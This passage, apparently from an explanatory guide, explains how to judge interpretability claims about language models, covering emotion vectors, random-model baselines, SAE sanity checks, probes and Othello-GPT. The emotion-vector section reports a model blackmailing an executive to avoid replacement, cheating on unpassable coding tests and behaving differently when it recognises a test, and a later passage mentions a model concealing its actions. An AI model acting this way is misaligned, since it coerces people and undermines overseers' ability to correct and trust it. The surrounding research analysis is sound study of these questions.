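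In a second, more demanding audit, *Position* (May 2026), Lin and Liu looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from an experiment. For example, when researchers patch a component and the output changes, they usually assume that the change took effect through the pathway they have in mind. That assumption can be wrong. In one case Lin and Liu describe, researchers patched what seemed to be the right direction for a feature and got the expected change in behaviour, then got the same change from a direction at right angles to it.

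None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's first sample had a section stating such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. In five, the authors treated a measure of success, such as the size of a patching effect, as if it proved the causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and a single coder read them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two human coders and again found no such section. This adds very little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which couldn't show whether a paper had one. The coders also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions (agreement was 0.26 on a similar scale). Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a measure of success for an argument, depending on how they resolved disagreements. The first sample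 does show that the field has no settled place for stating assumptions, but it doesn't show that researchers ignore them.

Neither audit shows that companies overclaim more than universities. Joshi and colleagues have not published their list of papers and did not compare results by employer. Lin and Liu included two Anthropic papers on sparse autoencoders and put both among the five worst cases, but the other three came from other groups. Both teams studied only technical papers, so the summary posts, videos and interviews that most people see remain unaudited.

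### How Anthropic made its emotion vectors

Anthropic's work on emotion concepts, published on 2 April 2026, is a good release to practise on, because it contains evidence from the first two rungs and wording that suggests the third. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 words such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character feels that emotion but the word itself and its direct synonyms never appear. Then they ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, and computed

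vector(desperate) = average over "desperate" stories − average over all the emotions

Finally, they removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues. The remaining direction distinguishes text about desperate people from text about people with other feelings.

The first tests measured associations. Across a large collection of other documents, the vectors responded most strongly to passages about the matching emotion. A cleverer test varied only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain. As the dose became dangerous, activation rose along the "afraid" vector and fell along the "calm" vector. Since only the number changed, the vectors must respond to more than emotional vocabulary.

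### What steering changed

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested interventions in a scenario where the model plays an email assistant at a company. The model learns that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical size of the model's activations raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0%. Adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to 0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

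They also used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of runs when they strongly subtracted "desperate" and about 70% when they strongly added it. They correctly call this a fourteen-fold increase, but it compares the two extremes, not the model's normal behaviour with either one. On one of these tasks, the unsteered model cheated 30% of the time. Adding a moderate amount of "desperate" raised this to 100%, and subtracting a moderate amount lowered it to 0%.

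The evidence on preferences is weaker than it looks. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an option raised that option's score by 212 points on average, enough on the usual scale to win about 77% of contests against an otherwise equal option. Steering with "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points. But they steered at 50% of typical activation size, ten times the strength in the blackmail figures above. When they steered at that strength and asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people, it talked about making someone's day brighter. They acknowledge that strong steering may degrade the model's perception of its input. Some of the 212-point increase may therefore come from the model losing track of what it was choosing.

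The main causal claim in Anthropic's summary post, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), is that activity patterns related to desperation "can drive the model to take unethical actions". The steering results support this, and the words "can" and "related to" are appropriately careful. Anthropic also asks in the post whether the vector drives the blackmail or merely correlates with it, and presents steering as the test, so it clearly distinguishes correlation from causation.

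The post is looser about scope than the paper, giving the 22% rate for a suite of scenarios, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues report it for one. Both say the experiment used an early, unreleased version of the model. The post adds that the released version rarely behaves this way. The paper gives a less reassuring reason for using the early version, which is that the final one is too aware of being tested to ever blackmail anyone in this scenario.

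The experiments also don't show that desperation is necessary for blackmail. Subtracting the vector eliminated blackmail in that scenario, but so did adding "calm", and steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced it. Sofroniew and colleagues say that many other representations presumably contribute.

### What "functional emotions" adds

Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and mediated by "underlying abstract representations of emotion concepts". The term groups the steering results together and proposes that they share an explanation, which is that the model has learned how desperate people act and draws on this when it plays the assistant. It does not refer to any further experiment. The hypothesis is reasonable, but when Anthropic writes that the model apparently "uses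 functional emotions", the verb belongs on the top rung of Joshi and colleagues' codebook, one above the rung for steering.

The term also suggests properties that the researchers looked for and didn't find. A person who gets terrible news stays sad for a while, even when reading something cheerful, but the vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words. They also respond in the same way whether the emotion is the user's, the assistant's or a story character's. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate classifier to find a lasting emotional state. It did well on its own test data, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so they concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training data. They say such a state could still exist in a form their methods miss.

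The paper states repeatedly that its results don't show that the model feels anything, and the post includes the same disclaimer in its second paragraph. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophy paper, similarly treats the findings as evidence about emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions". "Emotion-concept vectors affect behaviour" would be duller than "functional emotions" but would need fewer disclaimers.

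### Two alternative readings

Perhaps the vectors capture only the vocabulary of emotional stories. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and now faces arrest can leave out the word "desperate" and still contain many of the words that usually appear near it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. No network reads the story. Anthropic hadn't released its full set of stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories covering 12 emotions, which another researcher had generated with a Qwen model from the same instructions. Averaging the word vectors in a story picked the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

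Banning the emotion word therefore doesn't prove that a vector stands for a concept rather than a vocabulary. The result can't explain the Tylenol test or the steering, which Barenholtz says are the most likely sources of evidence about the model itself. Sofroniew and colleagues had partly anticipated the point. They found that similar emotions have similar vectors, called this unsurprising, and expected simple word embeddings to show much the same pattern.

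Researchers outside Anthropic have made a stronger claim from a similar precaution. The lay summary of *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes guiding a model to express different emotions in response to texts without emotion words. According to the summary, any differences in activation "can only be attributed to the emotion mechanism itself". But the guidance also differs between emotions, so "only" is too strong.

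Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, offers an alternative that does explain the steering results. On this view, the model represents the situation it is in, for example that its options are running out or that someone is watching. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors made from emotional stories partly align with the model's representations of those situations. Steering with "desperate" would then work because it pushes the model towards representing that few options are left, and the emotion would be a by-product of how the researchers chose their labels. The Tylenol test doesn't decide between the two readings, because a dangerous dose is also a situation the model could represent.

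Peiris points out that when steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating, the model's text could remain composed, whereas subtracting the "calm" vector produced cheating with outbursts in capital letters. In Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview, vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions and for personality traits such as perfectionism reduced them. Peiris thinks a shift towards cautious situations explains this better than a shift in mood.

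The composed cheating is weaker evidence than Peiris suggests, because people can also act out of desperation without showing it. The situational reading is also very flexible, since almost any behaviour fits some situation. But Peiris proposes a test that could count against either reading. Anthropic has studied episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing, but its report on them used SAE features and not emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors stay flat in those episodes while features for concealment are active, the vectors fail to detect something important, and monitoring a model for "desperation" would miss it. If the two rise and fall together, the emotional reading gains support.

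Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may be partly confounded by details of the settings in the stories. For now, it is safest to describe the "desperate" vector by how they made it, as the direction that distinguishes stories about desperate people from other stories.

### One claim at each rung

An accurate summary of the correlational evidence on blackmail is "Across six versions of the scenario, activation along the 'desperate' vector tended to be higher where the model blackmailed more often." This evidence alone doesn't justify the summary "desperation makes Claude blackmail people". Sofroniew and colleagues ran each version 50 times and say that the correlation isn't perfect.

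The middle of the three wordings is "In one test scenario, adding the 'desperate' vector to an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate from 22% to 72%." This is the strongest wording that the published experiments support, and the result is still striking.

A top-rung claim would be about a single run: "In this transcript, the model would not have blackmailed the executive if activation along the 'desperate' vector had been lower." Readers can easily infer this from the post, where Anthropic describes the vector spiking as the model notes that only seven minutes remain and decides on blackmail. But a spike during a decision is an association, and the steering results are averages over many runs. To support the claim, researchers would have to restart that transcript just before the decision, keep the same random choices, lower the activation to its level during the routine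 emails, and see whether the model still wrote the threat.

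## Checking whether chance or a random model would look as good

Even a carefully worded claim can rest on luck. Interpretability researchers usually have far more candidates than they can show, and they pick the best ones. Anthropic found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, but a post can display at most a few dozen. People can also find a theme in almost any set of examples, so a reader who sees one convincing feature learns little about the others.

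Suppose a meaningless feature has a 2% chance of looking meaningful, because the texts that activate it most happen to share a topic. If a researcher examines 100 such features, and their chances are independent, then

P(at least one looks meaningful) = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

If about one feature in 50 looks good by chance, a researcher who inspects 100 features should expect to find two good examples. Finding five for a post would take about 250 features, and a set of 30 million would contain about 600,000.

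A count is much harder to attribute to chance than an example. If researchers draw 100 features at random and each has a 2% chance of looking meaningful by luck, 12 or more will look meaningful less than once in a million attempts. Researchers don't know the 2% rate in advance, so they have to measure it by running the same analysis on something they know to be meaningless, such as a random direction or a model with random weights.

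### The dead salmon

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional content. The software had tested many spots separately, and some passed by luck. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for each test. With 100 tests, a threshold of 0.05% for each keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%.

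In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability methods can produce seemingly meaningful findings even in a model that has learned nothing. They replaced the weights of BERT, an early language model from Google, with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. Then they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple probe on the activations could still tell positive from negative reviews better than chance.

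A dead salmon has no information about the photographs, so its result could only have come from luck, but a random network does have information about its text. "Awful" and "wonderful" produce different activations even if the network has learned nothing about either word, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The probe's result is not luck, but it would be wrong to credit it to the model's training.

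To catch this mistake, Méloux and colleagues run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the model and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

Every layer of the trained BERT classified reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 20 random copies of the model. In probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

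This doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. With 20 copies, p can't go below 1/21, or 0.048, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold if even one copy does as well as the trained model. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers. Méloux and colleagues call the comparison "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same activations equally well, and beating a random model doesn't show which one is right.

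### Two interpretability illusions

Researchers had known about such problems for years. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) described neuron 221, the BERT neuron that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite against the field. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meanings of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with dates. In novels, the top sentences showed characters taking documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie out of bags and pockets.

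To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained those that most activated a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of neurons), and the rest contained sentences drawn at random. The annotators didn't know whether a set was random.

| What the ten sentences had in common | Sets examined | Both annotators saw a pattern |
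|---|---|---|
| They activated one neuron most | 25 | 80% |
| They lay furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Nothing: drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues could have reported that most neurons are meaningful if they had compared neurons only with random sentences. But they also tested random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and these looked just as meaningful. They explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of texts also occupies its own region of the activations, so a direction's apparent meaning changes from one collection to the next. Some directions kept a meaning across collections, and the researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

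Interventions can mislead too, because researchers often choose which direction to patch by automatically searching for the one that best produces the desired change in output. This is also a selection effect, with infinitely many candidates. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate the danger with a toy network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). It then outputs twice the second value plus the third, which gives x again. The first value has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

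Suppose we now run the network on 4 and patch in activations from a run on 10, but only along the direction that mixes the first two values equally. The hidden values change from (4, 0, 4) to (7, 3, 4), and the output becomes 2 × 3 + 4 = 10, exactly as if the input were 10. Although the network never used this direction, the patch worked because it used the difference in the first value to switch on the second, which is otherwise inactive. Its success therefore wrongly suggests that the direction carries the input.

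Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The model can supply "Mary" when a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops just before saying whom John gave some milk to. They searched one block of neurons for a direction that carries the order of the names. Patching along the direction they found cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the cut shrank to 13.5%. Patching the entire block slightly strengthened the right answer. A large effect from one direction is suspicious when the whole block that contains it has no such effect. By contrast, a direction in the model's main channel between layers passed the same check, with an effect of 141% before the removal and 128% after.

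Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches, though they credit the paper with moving the field forward. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that, in the toy network, a different but equivalent description of the hidden values would turn the illusory direction into the real one. But they argue that this defence rarely applies to real models, because the description would have to mix separate components. Whoever is right about the word "illusion", a patched direction is more trustworthy if the researchers also patched the whole component and got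 a compatible result.

### OpenAI's automatic explanations

A person can't read example sentences for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so in May 2023 OpenAI announced that it had automated the job. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of a neuron in GPT-2 XL based on texts that activated it, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activations.

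OpenAI announced that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, which meant that, according to GPT-4, they accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. That was about one in 300 of the 307,200 neurons, all of which OpenAI had explained. The 1.7% figure mentioned earlier is from the technical paper and uses a lower threshold. OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. It published the explanations and scores for every neuron, so outsiders could check the failures as well as the successes. The announcement was well calibrated, but a reader who remembered only the 1,000 neurons would have missed the most important part.

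Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues, including Potts, tested whether a neuron responded to all the texts that fitted its explanation and to no others. They also intervened on neurons to check for the effects that the explanations implied. Even the high-scoring explanations had high error rates, and the interventions showed little or no sign of the implied effects. An explanation can fit a neuron's strongest activity and miss much of the rest. Choosing the top third of a percent by score also tends to select explanations whose scores were raised by chance.

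### Sparse autoencoders on models that have learned nothing

Researchers later applied the same idea to SAE features, with a language model to describe each feature and another to test the description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether the scores would fall if the underlying model had learned nothing. (A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all current language models.)

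They used Pythia, a family of open-weight models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For one baseline, they replaced every weight with a random number, matching the average and spread of the trained weights. A second baseline did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. A third used the models before training. As a control that should fail, they fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of every token, so that a repeated word never had the same input twice.

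One study trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on trained models, random models, and a control with scrambled input, then sampled 100 features from each SAE. The random models' features scored about as well as the trained models' features. Only the control's were clearly worse.

In an untrained model, one feature responds to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". Such features are easy to describe and require no learning, because even a random network treats a given word fairly consistently. The trained model also has single-word features, but some of its features respond to many different words with a common theme, such as economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in the later layers of the trained models but not in the random ones, a difference that the average interpretability score does not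 capture.

Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. They were more careful in the later version, where they write that a high average score isn't enough to prove that SAEs have found meaningful features in a trained model, but that the result doesn't imply SAEs fail to find them. A company that announces "90% of our features are interpretable" may therefore be reporting an accurate number that an untrained model would match.

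### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They invented 3,200 features, each a direction in 100 dimensions, and built every sample by adding up about 20 of them. Some features were far more common than others. They then trained four types of SAE on this data, all with the correct dictionary size.

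All four SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. They recovered mainly the most common features. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all appearances, so an SAE can reproduce most of the data while missing nearly all the other features. This seriously weakens a claim to have found a model's concepts, especially if the dangerous ones are rare, but it matters much less for a claim that one particular feature tracks a common topic.

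Uneven frequencies are only part of the explanation. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but another type, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the 3,200 while reproducing about 67% of the variation.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for real activations the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which holds one direction per feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activations. The researchers set one half to random values and froze it while training the other. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. In the 2,304 dimensions of the model they used, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle apart, so a soft-frozen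 direction can turn towards a true feature but has practically no chance of reaching it.

The interpretability score measures how well GPT-4o-mini could describe 200 features and then guess from each description which texts would activate the feature. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary one and 0.5 for random guessing. The table gives three other results for BatchTopK SAEs on Google's open-weight model Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies something like a profession or a language. Editing measures whether researchers can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the others.

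| SAE | Probing | Editing | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.72 | 85% |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.66 | 0.73 | 79% |
| Frozen decoder | 0.69 | 0.55 | 57% |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.64 | 48% |

Korznikov and colleagues write in their abstract that their baselines "match" ordinary SAEs, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. This comparison has a small selection effect, because it uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline comes that close on everything. Across all their settings, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

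The soft-frozen SAE has nearly random directions but a fully trained encoder, and the encoder determines when a feature is active, which is what an interpretability score depends on. When the encoder itself was random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. So the 0.87 shows that the score hardly changes when the SAE's directions are nearly random, not that meaningless features look meaningful. Those directions matter because researchers use them to steer a model with a feature.

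Korznikov and colleagues rightly describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". When a company reports good scores on these tests, it is still an open question whether its SAE found the model's own concepts. Whether SAEs are useful in practice is a separate matter that depends on how they compare with other tools.

### An audit of the benchmarks

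Researchers usually use a standard set of tests called SAEBench to compare SAEs. If the tests are unreliable, a company can truthfully announce a better score for an SAE that is no better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a paper by one of SAEBench's own developers, examines six of the tests.

Two of the tests did badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers delete the SAE features most related to gender. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting the features for one category, such as a profession, damages the classifier for that category without affecting the classifiers for other categories.

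Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random choices within the test. In one common setting, targeted probe perturbation gave an average score of 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 before a reader could trust the difference. For the most reliable test, a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five, a difference of less than 0.01 was enough.

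A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also used artificial data with known features. He built a perfect SAE by copying the true features into it. On the spurious correlation removal test, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 SAEs he had trained in the ordinary way. When the test deleted 500 features instead of ten, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Scores on targeted probe perturbation, at its standard setting, had essentially no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones.

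Finally, he tracked scores during training. Both tests could give lower scores as training went on, even though training should improve an SAE. Most of the other tests could distinguish very different SAEs but were less reliable with similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, with different random starting points. On several tests, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds. A company that ran such a test once and announced the best variant would in effect be reporting a result of chance.

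The audit's checks during training used only one language model, and Chanin couldn't run the automatic interpretability test on artificial data, because those features have no meaning that words could describe. The test was quite repeatable on the SAE he used, where the smallest difference it could reliably detect was 0.016. If something similar holds for the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is real, though small. But repeatability doesn't resolve the objection from Heap and colleagues, since a test can consistently give a high score to a model that has learned nothing.

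### What to ask of a release

A reader should first look for the number of features, neurons or prompts that the researchers examined. "We found a feature for deception" is weaker evidence if they searched 30 million features than if they looked at 20, because a larger search is more likely to turn up a match by chance. A large search is legitimate and may be the only way to find a rare feature, but the researchers should then test the feature on new texts not used in the search. These should preferably come from a different source, because neuron 221 would have passed a test on more Quora questions.

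How researchers choose their examples also matters. A random sample shows how a method typically performs, but "selected examples" show only that such results are possible. If a paper doesn't explain how its authors chose the examples, it is safest to assume that they chose the best ones.

Then there is the score of a random control, which has to suit the claim:

| Claim | Suitable control | What a tie would mean |
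|---|---|---|
| "This neuron responds to X" | Random directions in the same activations | Any direction would look as meaningful |
| "The model has learned X" | The same model with random weights | The information was already in the input |
| "Our SAE found the model's concepts" | An SAE with random parts | The score doesn't depend on finding them |
| "This direction controls X" | Random directions of the same size, and a patch of the whole component | Any disturbance would do, or the patch created the effect |

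Few summary posts mention a control, but the paper may contain one. For example, Gurnee and colleagues used as a control a count of how often "damn" appeared in the J-space before Claude was trained as an assistant.

Sometimes one example is enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, as with Golden Gate Claude. Amplifying a random direction would be very unlikely to make a model keep bringing up one particular bridge, so the demonstration is good evidence that this feature affects whether the model talks about the bridge, even though Anthropic picked the feature from millions. We can't infer much from it about how well the other features work.

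## From a probe's accuracy to talk of world models

A probe can beat every random control and still support only a modest conclusion about what the activations contain. People who announce such results often say that the model has a "world model". This means an internal representation of how things in some domain are and change, which the model uses to produce its outputs. The phrase combines four claims, shown here for a model that predicts a taxi's next turn:

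| Claim | Evidence it needs | What that would look like |
|---|---|---|
| A property can be decoded | A probe that works on new examples | The probe finds the taxi's position on routes it wasn't trained on |
| The model represents it | Controls for what the probe could work out by itself | The same probe fails on a random network |
| The model uses it | An intervention with the specific effect one would expect | After researchers edit the position, the model turns as if it were at the new corner |
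| The representations form one coherent model | Tests in many situations, including unusual ones | Any two routes to the same corner leave the model with the same options |

A probe can show that information is decodable from a model's activations, but showing that the model uses that information requires causal evidence. Even that evidence doesn't establish that the model has a coherent world model, because it may use a taxi's position at every turn and still have half the streets wrong.

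### What a probe can learn by itself

The random copies of BERT showed that a probe can learn things the model didn't. For example, a probe meant to read parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is usually a verb.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Researchers assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabel all the text accordingly, and train the same kind of probe on the false labels. The model can't have learned these labels, so any success should come from the probe's capacity to memorise. Then

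selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If two probes both score 97% on the real task, but one scores 70% on the control and the other 92%, their selectivities are 27 and 5 points. The first probe is much better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective for parts of speech than small neural networks of similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that when selectivity is low, we cannot tell what the probe has exploited. The property may still be present.

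Researchers still use the idea. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will let the model answer directly once they are patched in. Early activations work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early an activation comes. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

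*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. In a control task, "love" has to be always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task, although other tests had suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The researchers questioned the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is therefore better for choosing between probes than for measuring what a model encodes.

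### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for a world model comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, such as "E3", never a board or a rule. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When they left every game that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%, so the model hadn't just memorised games.

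The probes were trained to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer, but at least 25% wrong on the random network. The random network was an important control because a flexible probe might have computed the board state from the moves by itself.

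To test whether the model used its representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. Then they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the right moves for such boards, so this is strong evidence that it uses the representation.

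*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so black discs are "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6% accuracy, while one for black and white reached only 75%. Adding one direction to the activations flipped a disc in the model's representation of the board about as well as the original, more complicated edits did. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong labels.

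If the model works out the board and then chooses a move, the board should be correct at an earlier layer than the legal moves are. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes had the moves right first, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that shortcuts may suffice when few squares are empty. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked in late positions, though, so the model apparently still uses it then.

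### A patchwork of local rules

In 2024 researchers examined the network in more detail. One neuron, for example, implements roughly this rule: if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the mistake. It also applies only to those squares, so other neurons must handle the rest of the board. The researchers found 610 neurons that almost perfectly detected patterns making one particular move legal. Their best guess was that the model relies on a large number of such rules, though they couldn't exclude that it also uses a more compact algorithm. Singh and colleagues later automated the search for these rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

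Local rules can add up to a correct board, so the patchwork doesn't rule out a world model, though some people take it as evidence against one. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer with eight layers can't update the board one move at a time over 60 moves, as a person would, so it needs some other method. The patchwork is mainly evidence against the claim that the model has learned the rules of Othello in the general form that people would state them. The philosophical paper *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits the transformer with an internal model of "the game rules and board state", but the evidence is much better for the board state than for the rules.

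*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports similar board features in all seven language models it trained on the game, so the original result wasn't specific to one network. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measures the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, which rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% above, which counts only the model's top prediction, but it gives less support to the claim that the model knows the rules.

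### A map of the world in Llama-2

A game has few rules, and researchers can check every position. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for something similar in Llama-2, Meta's family of open-weight language models. They ran place names from around the world, the United States and New York City through the model, along with news headlines and the names of historical figures and artworks. They then trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of each place and a date for each of the other items.

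For places around the world, the best linear probe reached an R² of 0.91 on places left out of its training. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for. Here, 9% of the variance remains as error, but variance is measured in squared units, so

standard deviation of errors / standard deviation of data = √(1 − 0.91) = 0.3

The typical error is therefore 30% of the spread in the data. Suppose the places' latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees and their longitudes have a standard deviation of 70 degrees. The errors then have standard deviations of 7.5 and 21 degrees. An error of 7.5 degrees north would move Paris roughly to the latitude of Edinburgh, and an error of 21 degrees east would move it to about the longitude of Lviv, in western Ukraine.

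Guessing the average position every time would make the errors more than three times as large as the probe's, so the activations do contain rough geography. But much of the variation in a worldwide dataset lies between continents, so a probe can get a high R² without placing cities accurately. The probe's accuracy also doesn't set an upper limit on what the model knows. Gurnee and Tegmark note that the model had probably never learned about many of the places, and it may store some knowledge in a form that a linear probe misses.

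The researchers' most informative control was to leave whole countries out of the probe's training. The probe placed a missing country correctly relative to others but got its absolute position wrong, and the researchers concluded that the probe had memorised absolute positions. They also tried different prompts, and reworded names like "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe wouldn't simply read the state's name. The rewording helps only partly, because the model has still processed "Iowa" by the end of the name.

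The first version of the paper had no interventions. Gurnee and Tegmark explained that the models had trouble with even basic questions about space and time, which made such experiments difficult. They later added some for individual neurons. Fixing one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade in which the model placed a famous song, film and book. They also switched off two "space neurons" and two "time neurons" and listed the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. With one of them off, for example, the model became worse at predicting the word "Europe" in a passage describing Mount Etna as one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. These selected examples show that the model uses some information about places and dates, but not that it uses a map, for instance to work out which of two cities is further north.

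### From "literal world models" to "basic ingredients"

In the first version of the abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that their results supported the view that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". In the last version, they wrote that further investigation is needed and that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They also changed what they contrasted with superficial statistics, from "a coherent model of the data generating process" to "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world".

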